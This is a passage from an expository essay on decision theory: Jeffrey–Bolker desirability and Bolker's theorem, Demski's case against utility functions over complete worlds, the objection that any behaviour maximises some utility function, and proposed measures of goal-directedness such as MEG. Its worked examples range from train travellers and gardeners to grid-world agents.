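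*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) applies a further objection of Jeffrey's to Savage. Suppose the states are rain and no rain, and the consequences include nuclear war and peace. The agent must then rank an act that brings war if it rains and peace if it doesn't. To take this act seriously, the agent would have to change its mind about what causes wars, and so change the beliefs that the procedure was supposed to measure.

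Even ordinary decisions fit Savage's framework badly. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, considers someone deciding whether to buy health insurance, with good and poor health as the states and income as the consequence. Savage requires each consequence to be equally valuable in every state, but money may be worth more to a sick person who has to pay for help, or less to one who can't enjoy it. He also requires the states to be independent of the act, but an insured person may take less care of her health. Describing the consequences in more detail helps with the first problem but makes a third requirement harder to meet, that the act and the state together determine exactly what happens.

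*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) turns these complaints into two conditions on any framework for an agent that regards itself as part of nature. The first, richness, requires the framework to include every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself. The second, austerity, requires it to leave out whatever the agent is certain can't happen. Savage's theory fails richness because the agent has no probabilities for its own acts, and it fails austerity because the agent has to rank acts it thinks impossible.

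Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whom Herrmann cites, argue that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts while it is deciding. One reader of the 2025 essay suggested that Savage's theory could be made rich enough by broadening what counts as a state, an act or a consequence. That would meet the first condition, but the agent would still have to rank every function from the broadened set of states to the broadened set of consequences.

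### One algebra of propositions

The only objects in Jeffrey's theory are propositions, such as "it rains", "the train is late" and "I take the bus". The agent has a probability and a desirability for each. Desirability is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. The propositions form a Boolean algebra, so an agent that can consider A and B can also consider "not A", "A and B" and "A or B". The agent doesn't have to consider any function that links them causally.

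One rule connects the two numbers. If A and B can't both be true, and at least one has a positive probability, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true.

The traveller with a train to catch valued catching it by bus at 10, catching it by taxi at 7 and missing it at 0. The bus gets her there in time four times out of five, and the taxi always does. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to take either. The probability that she takes the bus and catches the train is then 0.4, and the probability that she takes it and misses the train is 0.1. The desirability of "I take the bus" is

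(0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = 8

which is the same as its expected utility before. "I catch the train" is not an act, but it has a desirability too:

(0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 7) / 0.9 ≈ 8.3

If she becomes 95% sure that she will take the taxi, the second figure falls to about 7.1, because catching the train would then almost certainly mean she had paid for a taxi. The desirability of taking the bus stays at 8. Desirabilities in general depend on probabilities, as Schwarz observes in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows that the desirability of an act equals its usual expected utility when the states are independent of the acts, as they are in a well-made decision table.

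"A or B" differs from a lottery between A and B because nobody can set its odds. Herrmann gives the example of an agent who would rather receive a billion dollars in the post than have fine weather next week. Suppose nuclear war has a desirability of −1,000 and a probability of 0.001, fine weather has 10 and 0.5, and the billion dollars has 100 and one in a million, and that no two of them can happen together. "War or fine weather" then has a desirability of about 8, since if it is true, it is almost certainly because the weather is fine. "War or a billion dollars" has a desirability of about −999. The agent prefers the money to the weather, but adding war as an alternative to each reverses the preference. This does not violate Independence, because in a lottery the common part would have the same probability on both sides.

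### The axioms and Bolker's theorem

As in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the numbers come from preferences. The agent ranks every proposition except the impossible one, and its ranking is complete and transitive. In Herrmann's presentation the other conditions are these:

- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. If A ~ B, then "A or B" is exactly as good as each of them.
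- Impartiality: suppose A and B are incompatible and equally good. Take a proposition C that is incompatible with both and not equally good. If (A or C) ~ (B or C) for one such C, the same holds for every such C.
- Continuity: take a sequence of propositions in which each implies the next, and let A* be the strongest proposition that they all imply. If B ≻ A* ≻ C, then all the propositions from some point in the sequence onwards also lie between B and C. The corresponding condition holds for sequences that run the other way, from weaker to stronger propositions.
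- A complete and atomless algebra: every set of propositions has a strongest proposition that they all imply and a weakest one that implies them all, and the agent can divide any possible proposition into two smaller possibilities. ("Complete" here describes the stock of propositions, not the preferences.)

Impartiality is the least intuitive of these axioms. It concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are equally probable. Suppose both have a desirability of 2, and C has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.1. If A also has a probability of 0.1, "A or C" has a desirability of 6. If B has a probability of 0.3, "B or C" has a desirability of only 4, because B's higher probability gives it more weight in the average. "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable only if A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever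 C we use.

Bolker's theorem is that if preferences satisfy all these conditions, there is a probability function P and a desirability function V that obeys the averaging rule, such that A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). The agent therefore ranks propositions, including its own acts, by expected desirability.

Jeffrey admitted that Impartiality has little appeal to anyone who doesn't already think of propositions as having probabilities. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, the notes for a talk named after Jeffrey's book, compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles. He adds that without Impartiality, an agent that satisfies Averaging still gives each proposition a weight when it forms a disjunction, but the weights may vary with the level of desirability at which it compares them. A might outweigh B when the alternative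 is slightly better than both, while B might outweigh A when the alternative is much better. Then no single probability function fits these weights, and the agent isn't maximising expected desirability.

### How far preferences settle beliefs

Unlike Savage's theorem, Bolker's usually does not determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose a gardener cares only about the weather, thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and values rain at +1 and dry weather at −1. A second gardener also cares only about the weather, but thinks that rain has a probability of 0.75, and values rain at 2/3 and dry weather at −2. If they agree on the probability of everything else given the weather, they rank all propositions in the same order.

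We can check this on the proposition "either it rains, or it stays dry and this coin lands heads". Its desirability is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 1/3, for the first gardener and (0.5 − 0.25)/0.875, or about 0.29, for the second. Both gardeners rank it below rain and above the average prospect, which is worth 0. The second gardener is more confident of rain but values it proportionally less. The numerators are the same because probability times desirability is 0.5 for rain and −0.5 for dry weather for both gardeners.

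Bolker's uniqueness theorem gives the general rule. If P and V represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′ = P(cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b)/(cV + d)

provided that ad − bc is positive, that cV + d is positive for every proposition, and that cV(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is bound to be true. No other pair represents the same preferences. For the first gardener V(T) = 0. Taking a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we find that cV + d is 1.5 for rain and 0.5 for dry weather, so

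P′(rain) = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and V′(rain) = 1/1.5 = 2/3

P′(dry) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and V′(dry) = −1/0.5 = −2

These are the second gardener's numbers. The ranking survives because V′ = V/(0.5V + 1), which rises whenever V rises.

We can draw each proposition as an arrow whose width is its probability and whose height is its probability times its desirability. The arrow's slope is then the proposition's desirability, so preferences depend only on the order of the slopes. Switching gardeners widens each arrow by half its height (arrows pointing down get narrower), which changes the slopes but not their order. Demski discusses such transformations in *probability is real and value is complex*, which describes the ambiguity as the "wiggle room" between belief and preference that one would expect in real situations. This ambiguity does not arise in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because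 there the probabilities are given.

If we keep a, b and d as they are, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the probability of rain is 0.5(1 + c), which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. With c = 0.98, the gardener is 99% sure of rain, values it at about 0.5, and values dry weather at −50. She has the same preferences as a gardener who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Observing them learn would not distinguish them, because if both update by conditioning on the same evidence, their rankings still agree afterwards.

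Preferences still determine the ratio of the probabilities of any two equally desirable propositions, because the factor cV + d is the same for both. The two gardeners therefore agree that, given the weather, the coin is fair.

The probabilities become unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make cV + d negative for some proposition, so c has to be 0 and d has to be 1, and P′ equals P. An agent that can imagine only limited goods and harms doesn't meet this condition, but the probabilities can also be made unique by using information besides preferences. Herrmann reports results by James Joyce and Arif Ahmed which show that comparisons of confidence are enough if they satisfy suitable axioms. In the gardener's case, the single judgement that rain and dry weather are equally likely forces c to be 0. Savage needs neither unlimited desirability nor extra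 information because he assumes that a consequence is equally valuable in every state.

We may not be able to tell what an agent believes from its preferences alone. Any of the probability and utility pairs that fit those preferences will predict which propositions it prefers, but an observer who wants to know whether its beliefs are accurate can't choose a pair arbitrarily, because the probabilities can differ between pairs. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's probabilities because they set its goals themselves, which fixed its values and left only its beliefs unknown.

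### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses this framework to argue against a view of utility that he thinks many people take for granted. On this view, the agent's beliefs range over complete physical descriptions of the universe, utility is a function from these descriptions to numbers, and a computer program could calculate that function. Demski rejects all three claims but still considers himself an orthodox Bayesian.

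His first complaint concerns what the agent must know. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must include a way to find beauty in an arrangement of quarks. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition about a beautiful painting can have a desirability of its own, whether or not the agent has heard of quarks. The theory doesn't even require complete worlds to exist. A complete world would be a proposition that no further detail could divide, and an atomless algebra contains no such propositions.

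The second complaint is that the utility of a complete history may not be computable. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write a complete history as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and print 10 when it finds one. But if the agent never presses the button, the search never ends, because no finite number of 0s proves that a 1 won't turn up later.

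The agent can choose without evaluating an infinite history. Suppose it gives "I never press the button" a probability of 1/2, and gives pressing on the first, second and third days probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Before it starts, its prospects are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If a day passes without a press, the probability that it ever presses falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After a second day, these fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses.

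Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the essay, agrees that an agent shouldn't need to know physics to have preferences, but thinks the framework only hints at a solution. In her view, a full account would have to specify the language of the propositions and explain how desirabilities change with observation. She also thinks the framework is unnecessary for this purpose, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she helped to develop. It keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expectations with ones that allow for several probability functions at once.

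She is equally sceptical about the button, and doubts that anyone needs utility functions like this. The framework also doesn't always make the calculation possible. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random, and the agent presses the button on the day that matches the number of steps the program takes to halt. One can compute the probability that the agent presses the button on any given day, but not the probability that it ever does, because that requires knowing the probability that a random program halts. Demski's example therefore works only because its probabilities are so simple. He prefers an approach in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that isn't too easy to exploit, but concedes that such an agent might put off a worthwhile task for ever while always believing that it would get round to it.

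Herrmann thinks some writers have made too much of the lack of atoms, since one can still recover a utility function on possible worlds, much as one can recover a material's density at each point from the mass of every region. Demski's essay does show that an agent can have well-defined preferences without starting from such a function or being able to compute it. This weakens a common objection to describing a machine as an expected-utility maximiser, namely that no machine could assign a number to every possible universe. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use the same flexibility to extend the framework to agents that refine their values, and prove a theorem about the benefit of doing so that parallels the usual one about gathering information.

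Bradley wants to rebuild other decision theories inside the framework to see which extra assumptions each one needs. He and Orri Stefánsson have extended it to propositions about what might have happened. Winning nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 can then be worse than winning nothing on a long shot, so the Allais choices can maximise desirability. They also found that the extra conditions needed to recover standard expected utility imply highly implausible principles about belief.

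Mongin and Baccelli (2021), in *Expected utility theory, Jeffrey's decision theory, and the paradoxes*, share Bradley's view that rationality doesn't require everyone to maximise expected utility. But they think that the Bolker–Jeffrey theory is "too specific" to be the foundation he wants, and that redescribing the outcomes doesn't reconcile expected utility with the Allais paradox. They prefer to compare expected utility with the rival theories that such paradoxes inspired. Their view has some merit, because the averaging rule already weights values by probabilities, and anyone who doubts that a rational agent must do so will not accept the rule as a neutral starting point.

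### Evidential and causal choice

Choosing between acts requires a decision rule in addition to a ranking of propositions. Jeffrey originally recommended performing the act with the highest desirability, a rule now called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists object that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to see a doctor. She values being healthy at home at 10, being healthy but wasting time at the surgery at 9, being ill and treated at 3, and being ill and untreated at 0. People mostly go to the doctor when something is wrong, so she thinks she is 60% likely to be ill if she goes and 10% likely if she stays at home. The desirability of going is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4, and that of staying is 0.9 × 10 = 9. But going to the doctor doesn't make her ill, so a causal decision theorist uses her overall probability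 of being ill for both acts. If she thinks it 40% likely that she will go, that probability is 0.3, which gives 7.2 for going and 7 for staying, and the causal decision theorist concludes that she should go. Evidential decision theorists often reply that she already knows her symptoms, and that once she accounts for them, her decision gives her no further evidence about her health.

The Jeffrey–Bolker framework doesn't settle the choice between evidential and causal decision theory. Joyce (1999), in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, proves a theorem in Bolker's style for probabilities and preferences under a supposition, and uses it as a common foundation for both theories. In his view, they share an account of value but differ in the standpoint from which they assess an act. The choice of theory affects how much it matters that different pairs of a probability function P and a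 desirability function V can represent the same preferences. All such pairs rank the agent's acts in the same order of desirability, so the evidential rule gives the same advice whichever pair is used. The causal rule uses the probabilities of the states separately, so its advice can differ between pairs.

Austerity also makes it hard for an agent to explain why it rejected an act. Once the agent is certain that it won't perform the act, the act drops out of its algebra and has no desirability. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein reply that many apparent judgements about what might have been are really about the future. A person who walks into one of two rooms and finds that the money was in the other may say that she should have chosen differently, but the useful part of this thought is what she learns about the next pair of rooms. They accept that this doesn't explain every such judgement.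 Herrmann's dissertation adds that the algebra doesn't mark which propositions the agent can make true. He proposes that an agent regards something as under its control when its probabilities follow its desirabilities, so that it expects the better alternatives to come about.

### Losses and the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms

Bolker's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, does not show that violating its axioms leads to losses, so it gives no reason to expect a capable agent to satisfy them. Demski tries to provide such a reason in *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, where a bookmaker offers an agent a series of trades and then checks which propositions are true.

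He uses the familiar money pump for Transitivity. His argument for Averaging is new to this setting, and holiday vouchers can illustrate it. Suppose a woman has a voucher for Rome. She likes Rome at least as much as Paris, but she prefers a sealed voucher for one or the other, so she pays £1 to swap. When she opens it, she has either Rome or Paris and is £1 poorer, so either way she would have done better to keep her Rome voucher. Suppose instead that she likes the sealed voucher less than either city. If she holds it, she will pay £1 to exchange it for Paris, although by waiting she would have got Rome or Paris for nothing. If she prefers the sealed voucher in the first case because she enjoys the suspense, she isn't violating the axiom, because "Rome after a surprise" is a different proposition from "Rome".

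There is no equally direct argument for Impartiality. An agent whose weights shift with the level of comparison can satisfy Averaging, so neither voucher trade exploits it. To derive the rest of expected utility, Demski adds contracts that pay money if a given proposition is true, and defines the probability of a proposition as the price the agent puts on a $1 contract. Dutch book arguments then yield the laws of probability and the averaging rule. He proves that if an agent avoids all such losses, some probability and utility functions represent its preferences. He also proves the converse, that any agent with such preferences can value money and contracts in a way that avoids these losses. The functions may take infinitely small or infinitely large values, because the argument includes no loss for violating Continuity. Nor does it include one to support the requirement of a complete and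 atomless algebra, which Bolker's proof uses but Demski's does not.

Relying on contracts is a serious drawback. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it made no use of gambles, and Demski has to bring them back to show that anyone loses. He also assumes that the agent values each contract independently of the others and of how much money it has, and that enough money can outweigh any preference. He proves that these assumptions don't restrict the agent's original preferences over propositions, but he worries about whether the argument is too contrived and whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different theory.

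Demski's agent also looks at one trade at a time, like the victim of the simplest money pump. He suggests that the argument might be better addressed to an agent's designer than to the agent, but admits it is unclear why a designer should care about these particular scenarios. He obtains completeness by requiring the agent to choose something from every set of options, but an agent forced to choose between two options may pick one without preferring it or being indifferent between them.

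## The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function

The claim that capable agents behave like expected-utility maximisers would be empty if everything else did too, and a simple construction suggests that everything does. For a robot that only twitches, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the robot's actual history, from when it is switched on until it wears out, and 0 to every other history. The robot achieves the highest possible utility, so it is a perfect maximiser. The same construction makes a chess champion and a falling stone perfect maximisers.

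In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah gives a version that scores each step and also covers what the robot would have done in other circumstances. Suppose we know the robot's policy. For any history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from its policy scores less.

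Shah doesn't conclude that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is useless. Its axioms mostly concern lotteries, but someone watching the robot in a predictable world never sees it choose between them. The axioms then require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, which we can construct by putting the actual history first and tying all the others. The theorem tells us more about an agent that already has probabilities and a ranking of outcomes, especially if the outcomes are states of the world at a given moment rather than complete histories.

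Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because it might contain an excellent model of the world that never affects what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but in that case we expect machines to have goals because of what we know about the people who build them, not because of coherence. His reply seems right if intelligence means knowledge. The approximate coherence argument starts from competence instead, and a robot that only twitches doesn't take the gains available to it. Still, we need some idea of what counts as a gain, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

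*Formalising the intentional stance 1* proves that every system with inputs and outputs, including one that behaves randomly, has an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, though the interpretation may be trivial. Such an interpretation can specify the behaviour uniquely only if the system is deterministic. An optimal agent randomises only between options that it values equally, so its values don't determine how often it picks each one.

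### Momentary states and whole histories

The AI researcher Richard Ngo extends Shah's objection into a dilemma about whether utility is defined over states (snapshots of the world at one moment) or trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions). He argues that the first definition rules out too much behaviour, while under the second, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

If utility is assigned to states, Omohundro's taxi passenger is incoherent, because her circular tour leaves her where she started with less money. But assigning utility only to states also excludes sensible aims. A novelist might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. Nobody could tell from a single state whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a song from beginning to end would not be satisfied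 by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest. Many people care about keeping rules, such as not lying, as well as about the situation that results.

Another problem with states is that nobody returns to exactly the same one. After her circular tour, the passenger is older and remembers the ride. Strictly speaking, each of her choices was between new states, so the choices can't contradict each other. We usually ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore them.

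A utility function over trajectories can represent the behaviour of the novelist and the musician. Unfortunately, it can also represent the behaviour of the passenger, who may simply prefer trajectories in which she goes round in circles. Whatever an agent does, some ranking of trajectories makes it the best thing to do. Uncertainty makes it even easier to explain behaviour this way, because we can choose the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. For example, a man who carries an umbrella every day through a month of sunshine may hate umbrellas but feel sure each morning that it is about to rain.

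A compromise is to score each moment and add up the scores, as someone who wants the greatest total happiness over time would. This works for many ordinary goals, but not for the novelist's. A sum of yearly scores ranks 999 years with readers almost as high as 1,000, but she wants no gap at all. We could add to each state a record of whether a gap has occurred, but then we are choosing how to describe the state to suit the goal.

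Ngo traces the difficulty to a mismatch between the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns an agent's preferences at one moment between hypothetical lotteries with known odds, and the argument about AI, which concerns an agent's observed behaviour over time, under uncertainty. He finds no definition of coherence for observed behaviour that rules anything out without a subjective judgement about which features of the world matter. He would therefore stop using formal coherence to make predictions and talk instead about goal-directedness, because that term is at least openly vague.

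### Restricting what utility may depend on

One reply accepts that judgement and tries to make it less arbitrary. It groups together all histories whose differences don't matter to any person, company or training process, and lets utility depend only on the group. Nobody cares whether a robot twitches left, right, right or left, left, right, so no permitted utility function can rank one sequence above the other. The restriction suits Yudkowsky's argument that optimisation removes incoherence, because developers and training processes can respond only to differences they detect.

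The twitching robot still maximises one permitted utility function, the one that gives every group the same utility. Total indifference also satisfied Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem, so we have to exclude it separately. If we drew utilities at random from a continuous range, exact ties would almost never occur, but a real machine may still be indifferent to most of its effects on the world.

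The grouping has to come from outside the theorem. As Shah would point out, the argument now rests on facts about what people build. This makes the claim empirical rather than empty, but it could be false of a machine whose builders intend something else. Some researchers propose utilities over actions as a safety measure, for example.

### Requiring one function to fit many choices

Another reply is that the same utility function should fit many choices, including ones the agent could have faced but didn't, because a function invented for one history proves little. This requirement doesn't rule out Shah's construction if utility may depend on actions, since his function already covers every possible history. But if the options are outcomes that stay the same from one choice to the next, the requirement soon becomes hard to meet.

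Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of options on a list and is never indifferent. With three options there are three pairs and 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six of them fit a ranking, and the other two are cycles. With five options, 120 patterns out of 1,024 fit. With ten options there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, of which about 3.6 million fit. An agent that chose at random between each pair of ten options would look like a maximiser about once in ten million times.

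However, an observer can find evidence against a ranking only if she sees the right choices. If she sees the agent choose only between options 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 9 and 10, any pattern of choices fits some ranking, because these nine pairs cannot form a cycle. Most of the evidence against a ranking comes from the other 36 pairs. We can rarely collect it cleanly from people, because they remember the previous offer. With software we often can, by restoring the program to the same starting state and making a different offer. This greatly weakens Ngo's point that nobody faces the same state twice, at least for systems that we can copy and reset.

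Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that requires more than matching a list of actions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent gets only clues about the true state of the world. A physical system passes the test for a given POMDP if we can read its internal states as beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and if its actions are optimal given those beliefs and the POMDP's goal. But someone has to supply the problem and its goal, and if the goal values everything equally, every action is optimal.

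### Requiring the description to be simple

Demski concedes that utility theory, strictly speaking, excludes no policy, but he suggests adding an assumption of simplicity. We predict different behaviour if we expect an agent to have simple goals and beliefs than if we expect it to follow a simple policy. The claim then becomes that simple utility functions tend to explain what capable agents do.

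A warehouse robot moves around a floor of 10 × 10 squares, and from each square it can go north, south, east or west. Listing its behaviour means specifying one of four moves for each of 100 squares, which takes two binary digits (bits) per move, or 200 bits in all. A utility function is a shorter description of this behaviour only if it can be specified in fewer than 200 bits.

Suppose the robot always takes a shortest route to its charger and moves east or west first when it has a choice. To describe it as a maximiser, we need 7 bits to name the charger's square (2⁷ = 128, which is enough for 100 squares), a bit or so for the rule about ties, and a general program for finding shortest routes. That program may well take more than 200 bits, so a 200-bit list of the robot's move from each square may still be shorter. Now suppose the staff move the charger every day and the robot always finds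 it. A list would need 200 bits for each of the charger's 100 possible positions, or 20,000 bits, while the description as a maximiser hardly changes.

A robot that always goes north has a very short description, "go north". Adding that going north has utility 1 and that the robot maximises utility only makes the description longer. If someone filled in the robot's list of moves by tossing coins, the list could not usually be described in much less than 200 bits, and the utility function would have to contain all of it.

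We have to measure the complexity of the utility function and the beliefs together. Suppose the charger-seeking robot keeps making a detour around a shelf that the staff removed last week. The belief that the shelf is still there takes only a few bits to state and explains the robot's moves from dozens of squares. But if we could add a separate false belief for every odd move without increasing the measured complexity, any list of moves would again count as simple.

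Demski doubts that the usual coherence arguments show that capable agents fit simple utility functions, and he isn't sure what else supports the claim. He thinks that simple policies often describe real agents better, and that goals are most useful for predictions such as what people will do in unusual situations when they have time to think. Ngo replies that this usefulness may come from our everyday idea of a goal rather than from utility functions. For example, "never lie" is a simple goal in everyday terms but is awkward to express as a utility function.

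Simplicity also depends on the language of description. In a language with a single word for "whatever this robot does", the twitching robot has a very simple utility function. Translating a description into another language adds only a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the behaviour grows longer and more varied, but it can determine the result in small examples. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) discusses a definition of agency by Vanessa Kosoy that weights utility functions by the length of the shortest program for each. Applying it would require searching through all utility functions and all universal computers.

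### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

A practical alternative is to measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which later writers have adopted and criticised. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

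In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. To measure how well the hypothesis "it wants cheese" predicts its moves, we can assign a utility of +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how competent the mouse is. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, the method therefore takes the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything more. In a single decision, these policies have the form

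P(move) = exp(β × EU(move)) / [sum of exp(β × EU) over all moves]

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more often.

The next step is to find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. Here exp(β)/(exp(β) + exp(−β)) has to equal 0.8, which makes β the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. We then take the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to each move and average it over what the mouse does:

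0.8 ln(0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2) ≈ −0.50

A model that gives each move a probability of 0.5 scores ln(0.5) ≈ −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the improvement over this score, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves.

Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change MEG, because β adjusts. MEG is zero if the agent can't affect what it supposedly wants. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give this score a minus sign. The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions and options, so MEG is best understood as an amount of evidence.

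If we don't know the utility function, we can try a class of them and take the highest score, but this brings back the triviality objection. Consider a mouse that always goes left. It gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function over cheese predicts its moves better than chance, and its MEG for cheese is 0. But if utility can depend on the move itself, a function that rewards going left predicts the mouse's moves perfectly, and the MEG is 0.69. In general, every deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions if the class of functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. They avoid the problem by letting the user choose variables that exclude the agent's actions, and mention a penalty for complexity as an alternative.

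They tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its MEG fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, an optimal policy's MEG for the true goal also fell, because an easier task gives less evidence that an agent is trying. MEG stayed high when they searched over utility functions instead of using the true goal, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

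That result bears on an objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard. They ask how a measure could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this piece of cheese, or wants to eat it now, or wants to stop anyone else from eating it. On the grid, an agent trained on a wide goal did look as if it had a narrower one, and only a different arrangement of squares could have distinguished the two goals. They also consider a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it moves. We can't tell whether it wants to fall in, because trying and not trying look the same. This is less damaging if MEG measures evidence, since an observer who sees only this mouse has no evidence either way. Adding a second mouse is a more serious problem, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects of the other, and the usual methods for such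 problems take exponentially longer as the number of possible decisions grows.

In practice, MEG also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, may be intractable for large problems, and covers only the situations in which someone has measured it. Two policies that differ only in their first move can reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores.

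### Goal-directedness as a ratio of probabilities

Xu and Rivera measure a policy's goal-directedness by how much more likely it would be if someone had chosen it to serve a goal than if they had picked it at random. To model choosing for a goal, they draw a reward function uniformly at random and then take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. They divide the policy's probability under this procedure, called uniform reward sampling, by its probability under uniform policy sampling, where every policy is equally likely.

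Consider a robot that lives in two rooms and can either stay or switch in each. It has four possible policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 under policy sampling. Each room gives a random reward for every hour the robot spends there. If the left room is better, the optimal policy is to stay when in the left room and switch when in the right one. If the right room is better, the optimal policy is the reverse. Each of these two policies is optimal with probability 1/2, twice its probability under policy sampling, so its goal-directedness is 2. Always staying and always switching are never optimal, so they score 0. If the reward instead depends on the robot's moves, either of them can be optimal, and both get a positive score. Like MEG, the measure therefore varies with what the reward is allowed to depend on.

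In larger problems nobody can list all the policies, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from reward sampling, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. To account for simplicity, they use sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero except in a few states or moves. They expect policies that serve such rewards to plan further ahead.

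They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, and used optimal policies in half of them and random policies in the rest. The classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy took actions that left it in the same state, which random policies did more often. They also tried an analogue of sparse rewards by training a language model on only a few words of each text, but such training falls far short of giving the model a goal.

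### Predicting an agent somewhere new

A utility function is most useful if it predicts what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far such prediction is possible under fairly generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chose the action with the highest expected utility in that model. The observer knows the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and sees the results of each action. In the familiar environment, the agent's model gives correct probabilities for the results of every action, a condition they call grounding. The observer doesn't know the rest of the model, including what the agent expects if something in the environment changes.

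The method is to consider every causal model that fits the observations. If action A has a higher expected utility than action B in all of them, we can be sure that the agent won't choose B. The agent is weakly predictable if we can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if we can rule out all but one.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and recovery has a utility of 1. The observed results are these:

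| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy blood pressure, doesn't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, recovers | 20% | 20% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure, doesn't recover | 40% | 40% |

The system now has to treat people who also take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure, and we can't rule out either choice of treatment. Treatment 1 has cured every patient whose blood pressure was healthy, but those patients were only 40% of the total, and they may differ from the others in ways that affect how well the treatment works. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is healthy, so the system's model could predict anything for them. Its predicted cure rate for all patients could be anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0. The model could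 therefore predict that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 40 percentage points or better by as much as 80.

When the system has no further information about the patient, the general bound is

smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 = P₁(healthy, recovers) − P₀(healthy, recovers) − P(unhealthy)

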